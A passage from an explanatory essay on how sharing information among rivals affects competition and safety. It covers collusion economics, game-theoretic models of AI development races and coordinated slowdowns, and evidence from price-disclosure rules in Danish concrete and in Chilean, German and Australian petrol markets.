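Reliable news about demand would help the skippers in the same way. So a shared forecast can hurt buyers when the skippers compete every day, even if it benefits buyers when they compete only once.

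### Individual conduct and future plans

In *Information Exchanges among Firms and their Impact on Competition* (1995), a report for the European Commission, Kai-Uwe Kühn and Xavier Vives asked which information helps collusion most. Kühn developed the argument in *Fighting Collusion by Regulating Communication between Firms* (2001). Kühn and Vives were most worried about data on individual firms' past actions and about discussions of firms' future plans.

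Data on each firm's conduct make punishment cheaper as well as faster. If four firms see only the industry total, they may be able to tell that someone has cheated, but they can punish the cheater only by starting a price war that hurts everyone. If they see each firm's sales, the other three can go after the cheater's customers without cutting prices for their own, and the threat of punishment is more believable because it costs them less to carry out.

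Firms can also usually get most of the non-collusive benefits of sharing without this firm-level detail. To decide how much to produce, a firm needs to know whether the whole market is growing, and an industry total is generally enough for that. Individual figures add little to its planning but make its rivals much easier to monitor. Kühn and Vives's policy rules are largely based on this difference.

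Discussing future plans helps firms settle on a common price. Without such discussion, two petrol stations can only find a common price by experimenting with what they charge, and the station that raises its price first loses customers until the other follows. If they can announce tomorrow's prices to each other and revise them before anyone buys, they can reach $60 without either losing customers to the other.

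Talk doesn't need to be binding if firms use it only to choose among outcomes they would keep to anyway. Once both stations expect a price of $60 and both expect undercutting to bring it back to $50, each wants to do what it said it would. A rival's stated plans are worthless when it would gain by departing from them.

Advance notice can also remove the detection lag that lets Stigler's cheater profit. If a developer must tell its rivals about a new model three months before releasing it, they can start to respond before it has earned anything from the release.

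### Reports that nobody can check

Yu Awaya and Vijay Krishna showed in *On Communication and Collusion* (2016) that unverifiable claims can sustain collusion when firms compete repeatedly, even though rivals would ignore such claims in a one-shot market. In their model, firms cannot see their rivals' prices or sales, and each firm's own sales depend partly on luck.

The mechanism relies on firms' sales moving together when they charge the same price. Suppose both petrol stations charge $60 and report each week whether business was good or bad. Since both depend on the same traffic, their reports usually match. They agree to go back to $50 if the reports differ too often.

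A station that has charged $60 has good reason to report honestly. After a good week it expects the other station to have had one too, so an honest report is the most likely to match. A station that has secretly cut its price has high sales because it is cheaper, so its sales tell it much less about how the other station has done. It can lie, but it doesn't know which lie will match. Cheating therefore leads to more mismatches, even though nobody can verify any individual report.

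Awaya and Krishna found conditions under which firms that exchange unverifiable figures can collude almost perfectly, but would do clearly worse without the exchange. The result depends on firms' sales being closely related when their prices are equal and much less so when their prices differ, so it won't hold in every market. Even so, the fact that nobody can verify the figures is not a good defence of an exchange between competitors.

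In a later paper, *Information exchange in cartels*, Awaya and Krishna found that sharing only industry-wide sales totals can also make nearly perfect collusion possible. Each firm can subtract its own sales from the total to see whether its sales fell along with everyone else's or it lost business to a rival. Regulators often accept the sharing of totals because totals don't reveal who cheated, but firms may not need to know that if the punishment is a general price war.

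When very few firms pool their figures, each may be able to work out the others' from the total. Awaya and Krishna mention the Japanese competition authority's decision not to let two makers of titanium sponge exchange even aggregate figures, because each could find the other's sales by subtracting its own. A total for five developers would hide each one's figures better than a total for two, but not by much if one developer is far larger than the rest.

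David Spector's *Cheap Talk, Monitoring and Collusion* (2022) addresses another common defence, that the information will become public anyway. In Spector's model, firms aim to keep fixed market shares, and accurate sales figures come out after a delay. Before then, firms exchange early reports that nobody can yet verify. If one firm has sold more than its share by chance, it can give the business back over the following months. Without the early reports, the imbalance would last longer, and firms would have to rely more on price wars to discourage cheating.

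The early reports can therefore raise profits even though everything in them will eventually be published. So a private preview of something due in a public report six months later could still help AI developers coordinate.

### Higher prices without punishment

In all of these models, firms hold back because they fear what will happen in later months. *The Anticompetitiveness of a Private Information Exchange of Prices* (Harrington 2022) shows that sharing prices can raise them even when firms compete only once, with no cheating to monitor and no later price war.

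The paper draws on the case of a European cartel of truck manufacturers whose executives met regularly and shared list prices. Customers paid less than list price because dealers and sales staff later gave discounts. In Harrington's model, an executive chooses a price, learns the rivals' prices, and can then change the original price. Changing it takes effort, because the executive has to persuade colleagues or override the usual process.

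In ordinary competition, both petrol stations charge $50. Suppose the managers now choose tomorrow's prices, show them to each other, and can then change them at a cost of $18 in staff time. If both have chosen $54, each makes $864. Changing to $51 would earn either station $18 more, which only covers the cost of the change, so both stay at $54.

Neither manager starts below $54, because each knows how the other would respond. If the first station started at $53, the second station's manager would see this and could gain about $21 by changing price, more than the $18 cost. The second station would go down to $50.75, and the first would end up with about $799 instead of $864.

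If changing prices were free, each manager would pick the best price after seeing the other's, regardless of what they had shared before, and both would end up charging $50. If changing prices were impossible, the first choice would be final and sharing would make no difference. Harrington finds that sharing prices harms customers when the cost of changing them is neither too small nor too large.

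Harrington acknowledges that the basic mechanism was already known from guarantees that a customer will get the lowest price any customer gets, which also make later price cuts costly. Harrington was also an expert for plaintiffs in the trucks litigation, and an Amsterdam court quoted an earlier version of the paper when it found in 2021 that the cartel had harmed buyers. None of this affects the mathematics, but whether real executives have as much control over prices as the model assumes has to be established from evidence.

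In other models, sharing information benefits customers. Harrington discusses a 2019 paper by David Myatt and David Ronayne in which customers pay lower prices on average when firms know each other's list prices. But the firms could get the same benefit by publishing their list prices, so the paper is an argument for public prices and doesn't justify private meetings.

Harrington's paper is about prices, but the mechanism might also work for release dates. A developer can usually bring a launch forward, though doing so takes extra staff time and cuts into testing. If developers told each other their planned dates, each would have less reason to choose an early one, knowing that the others might then move theirs up too.

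### When cartel members prefer not to know

Some cartels limit the information their members share, which suggests that more information doesn't always help collusion. *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2018) describes a graphite cartel whose members passed around a calculator at meetings. Each secretly added its own sales, and then they all saw only the total. Members of other cartels sent their figures to an industry group, a statistical bureau or a consulting firm, which returned only aggregates. These cartels were plainly illegal, so they weren't withholding individual figures to stay within the law.

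Sugaya and Wolitzky distinguish three effects of better information on a cartel. It makes cheating easier to detect and helps members choose the best collusive price for current conditions. But it also helps a member work out when and how to cheat, and this effect can outweigh the other two.

They show this for cartels in which each firm stays out of the others' home areas. Suppose a firm is thinking of invading its neighbour's area, where it could sell 100 units a month that cost it $6 each. The neighbour charges $20 when demand has been strong and $10 when it has been weak, with equal probability. The invader has to charge slightly less than the neighbour to sell anything.

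If the invader doesn't know which price to expect, its best choice is to charge just under $20, which wins the area half the time and gains about $700 on average. If it sees the neighbour's sales figures, it can wait for a month when the price will be $20 and make about $1,400. Suppose an invasion leads to a price war that costs the invader $1,000 in every later month. The cartel then needs a monthly discount factor of at least 0.41 to survive if members can't see each other's figures, and at least 0.58 if they can.

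The main theorem in Sugaya and Wolitzky rests on several assumptions. Each firm must be able to tell when another firm has entered its home area, so that it doesn't need sales data to catch cheaters. It must also be able to set the best price at home without knowing about market conditions elsewhere. Under these assumptions, more precise information about rivals can only make it harder for the cartel to keep prices at the level that maximises its total profit.

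When the conditions hold only partly, a cartel may do best if its members share some information but not all. In one of their examples, firms don't always notice invasions, so better information makes both detection and cheating easier, and collusion is easiest when firms have partial information about each other. The best amount of information for the cartel is smaller when demand changes slowly, because last month's figures then better predict when cheating will be profitable.

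The result doesn't overturn the standard view for markets where firms compete for the same customers. If all firms see the same signals and act only on those, more precise signals can't hurt a cartel, because its members could always agree to act as if the signals were vaguer. Sugaya and Wolitzky also report that full transparency is best for collusion when firms with linear demand repeatedly choose quantities, or prices for products that differ. The fishing boats and the petrol stations are both markets of this kind.

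The evidence that real cartels kept secrets for this reason is suggestive. Sugaya and Wolitzky found only a weak statistical link between dividing up markets and sharing coarse data, and they accept that there may be other explanations. In *The Value of Privacy in Cartels*, Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner describe a closer match, a group of firms that rigged auctions. When the group was worried about defection, it kept the winning bid secret from the members who were supposed to lose, so a member who cheated might fail to undercut that bid and lose the auction anyway.

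Developers who sell to the same companies and programmers look more like the petrol stations than like firms with separate home areas, so the standard view is the safer starting point for them. If they specialised, say with one dominating coding tools and another consumer chatbots, Sugaya and Wolitzky's result would become more relevant.

Regulators can learn from their paper that a cartel sometimes wants an independent body to hand out anonymous totals, but they would be mistaken to read it as a defence of openness between rivals. In the safe harbor that the International Center for Law & Economics proposed for data pools, excluding current prices, output and business plans is therefore at least as important as the third party's independence.

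### The suspicion applied to AI companies

In 2026, AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown in development, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. "Moat-digging" refers to a somewhat different worry from collusion, that the companies would keep new competitors out. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted that the companies were sincere in asking for more safety regulation and antitrust exemptions at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

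Hanley and Rao (2026), in the Washington Monthly article *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, more bluntly call the request for an exemption "a ruse". They also discuss how to structure developers' talks about safety "until real leadership arrives in Washington", and don't conclude that such talks should stop.

The theory partly supports their caution about an exemption. To coordinate a slowdown, developers would have to discuss future plans and check what each other was doing, the two kinds of exchange that worried Kühn and Vives most. An exemption broad enough to cover both could remove much of the uncertainty that makes collusion difficult.

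But the theory can't show that the request is a ruse. Developers who wanted to restrict competition would ask for permission to share their plans and monitor each other, and so would developers who feared what they were building and didn't trust their rivals to slow down.

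## The restraint view: under a shared hazard, rivals need to see each other

Developers who fear what they are building have a reason to watch each other that is unrelated to prices. According to the restraint view, each might slow down if it knew the others would too, but none will without a way to check.

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, start from this exchange and ask when firms that care only about profit would stop.

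### A danger that everyone bears

Suppose two developers are each worth $100 billion if there is no disaster. A developer that races while the other holds back takes $20 billion of the other's value. Racing also risks a disaster that would leave both worth nothing. The risk comes from whoever is furthest ahead, so it is the same whether one developer races or both do. The table shows a developer's expected value in billions of dollars.

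| | 10% risk | 20% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 100 | 100 |
| It races alone | 108 | 96 |
| It holds back while the other races | 72 | 64 |
| Both race | 90 | 80 |

At 10% risk, each developer does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and each ends up with $90 billion instead of $100 billion. At 20% risk, a developer prefers to hold back if the other does, because racing alone is worth only $96 billion, but it prefers to race if the other races. There are then two equilibria, one where both hold back and one where both race, and which one they reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

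Racing has an externality, a cost that one party's choice imposes on others. At 10% risk, a developer that races alone gains $8 billion and costs the other $28 billion. About $18 billion of that loss is business that moves to the racing developer, and customers usually gain when firms compete for business. The other $10 billion comes from the danger, which benefits nobody and also threatens customers.

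A bigger danger doesn't always make developers more careful. At any level of risk in the table, a developer that expects the other to race is worth a quarter more if it races too. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) develops this point in a model where the winner takes nearly everything and each side assumes the other is already accelerating. The loss from a catastrophe then appears in a developer's payoff whether it deploys or waits, so it cancels out of the decision. Tan concludes that a worse catastrophe doesn't slow the race but does widen the range of conditions in which developers deploy at an expected loss.

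Tan contrasts this with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which restraint is stable once the danger outweighs the advantage of being first, as in the 20% column. The two results differ mainly in what developers expect of each other. Tan's pessimism is justified if a developer's restraint can't change what its rival does, which is certainly the case if the rival can't see the restraint.

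### When knowing a rival's capabilities makes things worse

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) found that a race can become more dangerous when developers know more about each other. Much of this literature builds on the model in their report, which became a journal article in 2016.

In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level. Otherwise there is a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to each other team, where *e* is the teams' enmity. When μ is large, capability matters much more for winning than cutting corners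 on safety does.

Armstrong and colleagues compare three situations: no team knows any team's capability, including its own; each team knows only its own; and every team knows everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams.

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| *e* = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| *e* = 0.5, μ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

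Public knowledge is dangerous when two teams are close. Suppose enmity is 0.5 and the leader's capability is 0.3 above the other team's. If the leader chose full safety, the other team could win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.7, and it would prefer that to letting the leader win, which is worth only 0.5 to it. So the leader has to cut its safety to 0.6. The other team would then have to go down to 0.3 to win, which is no better for it than letting the leader win. The leader stays ahead, but with a 40% chance of disaster. With a lead of 0.5 or more, it could have chosen full safety.

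When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones cut corners and the strong ones don't need to. The winner is likely to be reckless only if every team is weak, and when μ is large, that is less common than a close race. When teams know nothing, none of them has particular reason to think that cutting corners will decide the race.

The second row of the table shows that public knowledge can also be safer than private knowledge. Armstrong and colleagues report this for cases where both enmity and μ are low. More information therefore does not always increase the danger in their model, although total ignorance is the safest of the three situations throughout.

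Developers can change their level of enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a pledge to the model, under which the winner gives part of its profits to good causes. Suppose *e* is 1, μ is 2, and everyone knows all the capabilities. If the winner gives away two thirds of the prize, and the teams value those donations half as much as their own profits, the pledge has the same effect as halving their enmity. The chance of disaster falls from 42% to 23%, and each team's expected payoff rises by about a third despite the donation. In the model, teams also rarely want to leave the pledge once they learn each other's capabilities.

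### When luck decides part of the race

In the original model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, study two countries in a similar race but leave room for luck. If the countries' scores are k₁ and k₂, country 1 wins with probability

e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂)),

where e is now the mathematical constant and *m* measures how decisive a lead is. At *m* = 0 the race is a coin toss, and as *m* grows the model approaches the original one.

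They find that public knowledge leads countries that are far apart to compete less, but leads countries that are close to cut safety sharply. Which effect is bigger depends on *m*. In one of their examples, with high enmity, public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge when *m* is above 6 and safer when it is below. At *m* = 6, a country that is level with its rival can raise its chance of winning from 50% to about 65% by giving up a tenth of full safety. When cutting corners helps less than that, close rivals have less reason to do it, so public knowledge is safer overall.

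Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with two Cold War cases. In the late 1950s the US believed it was far behind the Soviet Union in long-range missiles and built them in a hurry. By 1961 it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4, so accurate information might have prevented much of the build-up. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, by contrast, the US learned that it was narrowly behind in a race it had not been treating as urgent, and sped up. These cases make the mechanism easier to believe, but they can't test it, because many other things drove the Cold War.

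It is unclear how decisive a lead is in frontier AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a high *m* when a new technology is an improved version of an existing one, which describes many new models. But the number of competitive developers has grown, so a lead evidently hasn't shut others out. They also find that a race is more dangerous when the loser's safety matters as well as the winner's, because each side then gets less of the benefit of its own care. This result is more worrying for AI because several frontier developers are running risky systems at once, so the danger doesn't come only from whoever finishes first.

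In all of these models, the teams or countries choose their safety levels once, simultaneously. They may know how capable a rival is, but they can't see what it does and respond. One-shot models of pricing also leave out such responses, and including them changes the conclusion about information here too.

### Seeing a rival stop

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that advance at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. The danger of disaster depends only on the more advanced firm and ends when both have stopped. It is measured as a hazard rate, where 0.1 a year means roughly a 10% chance of disaster over a year.

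Suppose a year of a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 50%, and a year of its rival's progress lowers it at a rate of 25%. The hazard rate starts at 0.1 a year and rises exponentially, reaching 0.25 after 2.3 years and 0.5 after four.

If each firm sees at once when the other stops, both stop after four years. By then the hazard rate has caught up with the 50% growth that a firm gets from its own progress, so continuing is not worthwhile even if the rival has stopped. Before that point, a firm whose rival stopped would carry on alone. After it, either firm can stop without fear of being left behind, because the other will see this and stop too.

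Four years is still too long for the firms themselves. When both advance, their profits grow at only 25%, because each firm's progress hurts the other. Both would be better off stopping after 2.3 years, when the hazard rate reaches 0.25. The chance of a disaster would then be 31% instead of 63%. Perfect visibility ends the race, but each firm is still tempted to take business from its rival. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms might stop earlier if they could restart after stopping, because each could then threaten to resume.

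The outcome is worse when firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped. When one firm stops first, a rival that hasn't noticed keeps improving, so the first firm falls behind and the danger remains. If the rival takes long enough to notice, stopping first is a mistake, and there is an equilibrium in which both firms race until disaster strikes.

For a constant hazard rate λ that is higher than α, this equilibrium exists when the average time it takes to notice a stop is longer than

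(λ − α + β) / (r·α),

where α is the growth in profit from a firm's own progress, β is the loss from its rival's, and *r* is the rate at which firms discount the future. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, α is 0.5, β is 0.25, *r* is 0.1, and a period of racing carries a 63% chance of disaster (λ = 1). The limit is then 15 periods, so even very poor monitoring would do. If λ is 0.55 and *r* is 0.5, the limit falls to 1.2 periods. Monitoring therefore matters most when firms are impatient and the danger is moderate.

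Faster monitoring rules out endless racing but can leave the firms in a war of attrition, in which each waits for the other to give up first. Both want the race to end, but the firm that stops second gets to improve a little more before it learns that its rival has stopped, so each holds out while the danger grows. Faster monitoring shortens this extra period of progress, which reduces the gain from holding out. Fudenberg and Koh show that, once monitoring is fast enough, the expected delay shrinks roughly in proportion to the time a firm takes to notice that its rival has stopped.

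### When faster monitoring backfires

Firms may also doubt that a rival would ever stop. Fudenberg and Koh model this doubt by supposing that each firm might be a "crazy type" that races no matter what. If firms trust each other too little, every equilibrium of the model ends in disaster.

With an intermediate level of trust, better monitoring can make the outcome worse before it makes it better. In the paper's example, each firm thinks there is an 8% chance that the other is rational. If firms take three periods on average to notice that a rival has stopped, rational firms can stop at once in equilibrium. If they take one period, this equilibrium disappears and both race until disaster, because each firm now loses little by racing until it sees that the other has stopped. If they take half a period, a firm becomes willing to stop first, because a rational rival would soon follow.

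An 8% chance is enough in this example only because racing is so deadly that firms have little to lose by trusting each other. More generally, a scheme that lets developers confirm a rival's pause fairly quickly, but not quickly enough to make pausing first safe, could encourage each of them to wait for another to pause first.

The model also assumes that stopping ends the danger. If existing systems stay dangerous, Fudenberg and Koh show that firms respond much more to how fast the risk is growing than to how high it already is. Higher background risk can even prolong the race, since firms that may lose everything anyway have less to protect.

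### Keeping pace with safety

A developer is more likely to slow down for a while than to stop for good. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can choose any speed from zero to full and change it at any time. The model also includes a safety threshold, below which technology is safe, that rises steadily as safety research and institutions improve. If the leading firm's technology goes above the threshold, both firms are in danger until the leader pauses long enough for the threshold to catch up.

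The firms can race, or they can pace themselves by advancing only as fast as the threshold. In this example, profits are the same as before, the threshold rises at half of full speed, and the hazard rate above it is constant. If both firms start at the threshold, the outcome depends on the hazard rate.

- **Below 0.125 a year**, the firms can't sustain pacing. Their profits grow at 25% a year if both race and 12.5% if both pace, and the danger is too small to justify giving up the difference.
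- **Between 0.125 and 0.25**, racing and pacing are both equilibria. The firms are better off pacing, but neither wants to slow down beside a rival that never will.
- **Above 0.25**, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium. Slowing down alone costs a firm 25 percentage points of growth a year, and avoiding the danger is now worth more than that, at least for a while.

In the middle range, the firms can sustain pacing the way the petrol stations sustained $60, because the punishment for speeding up is a permanent race. Fudenberg and Koh show that faster progress in safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, because firms then give up less growth by waiting for it. But pacing has to start before safety falls too far behind. After that, the leading firm prefers to keep racing, because the wait for safety to catch up would be long and dangerous anyway.

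In the analysis so far, each firm sees the other's progress immediately. But developers have internal models that the public learns about only later. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a deployment lag, a fixed time between building a model and releasing it. A firm that secretly speeds up can then build a lead before its rival finds out. If the lag is a year and safety advances at half speed, the lead equals six months of full-speed progress, and the rival can't erase it by racing.

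The table uses their formula to show the longest lag at which pacing can last in the same example, with firms that discount the future at 30% a year.

| Hazard rate above the threshold, per year | Longest deployment lag |
|---|---|
| 0.12 | Pacing fails at any lag |
| 0.13 | 3 months |
| 0.15 | 14 months |
| 0.20 | 4.5 years |
| 0.25 | Pacing can last at any lag |

Transparency about internal models therefore matters a great deal, but only when developers think the danger is moderate. If they think it is small, watching each other won't make them slow down, and if they think it is very large, they have reason to slow down even when they can't see each other. The limits also change quickly with the hazard rate, which nobody can measure, so it would be rash to tell regulators that a particular delay is short enough.

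Fudenberg and Koh suggest that developers could shorten the detection lag by letting an outside evaluator, such as the nonprofit METR, track their internal research. A shorter lag would help restraint for the same reason it helps a cartel. An evaluator that reported on speed but not on prices or customers would help restraint more than it helped price-fixing.

A developer can use an unreleased AI system to speed up its own research, and such a system could cause harm inside the company. In the model, systems earn nothing and endanger nobody until release, so hidden progress is more worrying than the table suggests.

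The model also helps explain why this view of information differs so much from Armstrong and colleagues' view. Their teams learn how capable a rival is and then make a single choice, so a close race makes them reckless. Fudenberg and Koh's firms learn what a rival is doing and can respond, which makes a secret sprint less attractive. A real disclosure often contains both kinds of information. For example, a test result for an unreleased model shows both whether its developer has kept to an agreed pace and how close the race is.

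### The prize and the pace

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to estimate how much competition speeds up AI developers, which neither of Fudenberg and Koh's papers attempts. The model has three developers and covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer decides how much of its computing power to use for making its AI more capable. It devotes a fixed 5% to safety research and uses the rest to serve customers.

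Going slower gives safety research more time before each new level of capability. To show why developers don't take that time, Gan calculates how much an extra month of delay must reduce risk before they accept it. Gan measures risk by the cumulative hazard, which is the hazard rate added up over the whole period. When the total is small, one point of cumulative hazard is roughly a 1% chance of catastrophe.

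When a rule binds all three developers, delay costs them only interest on their future profits, which Gan sets at 0.25% a month. They therefore accept another month of delay if it lowers the hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points.

A developer that slows down alone also becomes less likely to win the commercial prize for leading the market. In the baseline, it loses another 2.5% a month this way, for a total of 2.75%. And when one developer slows down, the hazard falls by only a third as much as when all three do. A racing developer will therefore accept a month's slowdown only if it is worth at least three times 2.75 points, or about 8.3. Gan calls the lower chance of winning the prize "the contest" and the failure to count the full danger "the hazard externality". The two multiply, so their combined effect is much larger than either alone.

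| | Computing power spent on capability | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, but speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

If all developers spend 25% of their computing power on safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe is 54% when they race and 4.1% under a common rule. The extra safety research helps, but racing developers offset part of the benefit by also spending more on capability. Audits that improve safety without limiting speed, like those in the White House Accord of September 2026, do not remove the incentive to spend more on capability.

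One developer's restraint also does much less than a common rule. If one of the three slows down to the pace of the common rule, the other two cut their spending on capability from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, but the common rule would reduce it by about four times as much. A developer that secretly broke the rule would improve its chance of winning the prize, so developers would still need to monitor each other.

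In Gan's model, adding competitors also makes the race more dangerous. The chance of catastrophe is 53% with two developers instead of three, and 81% with four. Competition authorities, by contrast, usually welcome another competitor, partly because it makes collusion harder.

### Publishing everything

Gan also finds that if all developers published their capability findings immediately, they would slow down to the pace of the common rule without any agreement about speed. Nobody could get ahead, so speed would no longer help anyone win the prize. Each developer's research would also advance all of them, so each would take into account the full danger its research added, which would remove the hazard externality.

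Gan's result requires discoveries to reach every developer at once, which is much more than letting rivals see each other. An evaluator can confirm how much computing power a developer spends on research without giving that developer's discoveries to anyone else.

Real publication would fall short of this. Each developer could keep a temporary head start by publishing late, and would have a reason to speed up any research it kept private. Published findings also reach people who might misuse them and foreign rivals, which Gan leaves out. The result is therefore more useful as an explanation of what drives the race than as a recommendation to publish everything.

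### How much weight the numbers can bear

Gan's numbers describe a scenario and are not a forecast. The 18 months and the 75% chance of catastrophe come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan chose the strength of the contest so that racing developers would spend 50% of their computing power on capability. Because that 50% is an input, the model can show how strong the contest would have to be to explain such a race, but not whether developers really race this hard.

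When Gan starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of the baseline 75%, a common rule lowers it to 3.8%. Developers still race too fast, but the rule prevents much less harm. The prize is also less clearly the main cause of the excess speed. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule in the baseline and 69% in the milder case. If Gan removes the hazard externality first, the contest accounts for only 39% of the gap in the baseline and 20% in the milder case.

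The common rule maximises the developers' joint payoff, much as a cartel price maximises joint profit, so it isn't necessarily the best pace for society either. Gan leaves out consumer surplus, and therefore what customers lose by waiting years for better AI, as well as what people outside the industry would lose in a catastrophe. Counting customers' losses would favour going faster and counting everyone's risk would favour going slower, but Gan doesn't estimate which matters more. The model's developers also earn nothing from customers during the takeoff period, so waiting 69 months is easier for them than it would be for a real company with bills to pay.

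### Where the three views disagree

The economic models behind the three views make different assumptions about the market, so they don't contradict each other, and choosing between the views depends on questions of fact. Do firms that can see more of each other compete less, or do they mostly just plan better? Could frontier developers keep prices high even with all the information they wanted, given how fast their products change and how many firms are trying to catch up? When an AI model comes out later than it would have under full competition, have customers lost something, or has the delay protected them from a danger they would have shared? Do developers that cooperate on safety end up with more of it, or does each do less because it can rely on the others?

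## Evidence from markets where rivals saw more

Governments have required firms to publish their prices several times, so that customers could shop around. Rivals can see the same prices, so economists can check whether firms compete less when they know more about each other. Prices rose in some of these markets and fell in others, depending largely on whether customers used the information. Much of the evidence comes from petrol stations, whose prices are easy to observe and whose product hardly varies.

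### Concrete in Denmark

In October 1993 Denmark's competition authority decided to publish the actual prices that individual firms charged for ready-mixed concrete. Firms had public list prices but gave customers confidential discounts that averaged a quarter or more of the list price. The authority hoped that building contractors would bargain harder once they knew what others paid.

*Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination* (Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard, 1997) followed prices at 18 plants in three regions. Between January and October 1994, they rose by 19% on average, while consumer prices rose by about 2%. Around the city of Aarhus, most of the increase came between April and July, just after the first figures came out. Prices at four plants there had varied by up to 30% around their average but ended up within about 2–4% of it, and the largest discounts disappeared.

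Concrete keeps for only about two hours in the lorry, so usually fewer than five plants can serve a given customer. Each local market is therefore a small oligopoly, and Stigler expected secret discounts to undermine collusion in such a market. A trade association might have struggled to expose these discounts, because a firm that gives them has a reason to lie about them. The authority avoided this problem by collecting invoice prices.

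The main doubt is that Albaek and colleagues had no data for comparison from before 1994 or from regions where the authority published nothing. Construction was also recovering from a recession, and Danish concrete production rose by almost 20% in 1994. They think the recovery explains little of the price increase, because plants had plenty of spare capacity and cement, the main ingredient, was getting cheaper.

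The differences between regions support them. Prices rose much less in Copenhagen, where the authority covered only half of the plants, and in northern Jutland, where plants were too far apart to compete much. But the 19% comes mostly from the Aarhus region, which had about 70% of the weight in the average, so the study is good evidence about Aarhus but much weaker evidence about Denmark as a whole. Albaek and colleagues also point to research on American railways, where grain freight rates rose after Congress made the railways disclose the terms of individual contracts.

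The Danish authority gave up on the policy in 1996. It had found that actual prices were now closer to list prices, but only because actual prices had gone up.

### Petrol in Chile

In 2012 Chile made petrol stations post their prices on a government website and update them within 15 minutes of any change at the pump. Santiago joined in March and the rest of the country followed in stages by July. *Who Benefits from Information Disclosure* (Luco, 2019) uses this staggered rollout to compare stations already on the website with stations in cities that hadn't joined yet. No such comparison was possible for Danish concrete.

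Stations' margins (the pump price minus the wholesale price and taxes) rose by about 9%. Luco estimates that this was worth about $27,000 to the average station in 2013. The four largest brands all raised their margins by similar amounts, so the increase doesn't seem to come from one company changing its policy.

The effect on margins ranged from a rise of around 12% in the poorest areas to a fall of 4% in the richest. Luco also had data from a smartphone app showing where people were when they searched for petrol prices. Margins were highest where people searched a little and lower where they searched a lot. Luco's explanation is that stations everywhere started using the website to watch each other, while drivers used it heavily only in some places.

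The whole country had joined within five months, so the comparison group didn't last long, and the data cover only four groups of regions. Luco gets almost the same estimate from data that stop in August 2012, which is reassuring. The finding about searches is less secure because it is a correlation and the app can't distinguish a driver looking for cheap petrol from a station manager checking on a rival.

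### Petrol in Germany, where prices fell

Germany introduced a very similar policy in September 2013, requiring every station to report each price change in real time to a central database. App developers could use the data for free if they passed it on to consumers, and a year later the competition authority listed 44 websites and app developers that did so.

Montag, Sagimuldina and Winter (2026), in *When Does Mandatory Price Disclosure Lower Prices*, compared German prices after the change with prices in France, where the rules stayed the same at the time. In a summary of the research, Montag reports that diesel became 2–4 euro cents a litre cheaper and petrol 4–6 cents cheaper, about 2% and 3% of the price. These effects are large because the retail margin was only about 10 cents, and most of what drivers pay is tax and the cost of crude oil.

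One reason the same kind of policy had opposite effects in Chile and Germany is that German stations already knew each other's prices very well before the database existed, as Montag points out. They therefore learned little from the new data, while many drivers learned a lot.

Differences within Germany fit this explanation. Diesel prices fell less than petrol prices, and diesel drivers, who drive about twice as far as petrol drivers, were probably already paying more attention to prices. Prices fell more at stations with more competitors, and least at stations with no rival within 5 kilometres. They also fell further when local radio broadcast them.

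Because the comparison is between two countries, something else may have affected German fuel prices in 2013, though it is hard to think of anything else that would have affected petrol more than diesel, and stations with rivals more than stations without them. The result may not hold elsewhere. Bernhardt, Breiderhoff and Dewenter (2025), in *New Evidence on Price Effects of Transparency Regulations in European Fuel Markets*, found that the effects of transparency rules varied a lot between Austria, France and Germany, with no notable change in France.

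Customers also benefited in two other cases. *Price Uncertainty and Market Power in Retail Gasoline* describes an Italian motorway where drivers had no information about prices at the stations ahead until a roadside sign began to show prices at the next four. Luco cites an estimate that signs of this kind reduced margins on the Italian motorway by 20%. The signs are close to an ideal case, because drivers didn't have to look anything up. Prices also fell at Israeli supermarkets after they were required to publish them online, though only after several months.

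### When one firm stopped seeing the others

Australia's competition authority tried to limit what petrol retailers could see of each other's prices. The five big retailers used a platform, run by Informed Sources, that showed them each other's prices at every station, updated every 15 or 30 minutes. Drivers had no access to it. In 2014 the authority alleged that retailers were using the platform to propose price increases and check whether the others followed. Coles, one of the five, left the platform in April 2016 under a settlement.

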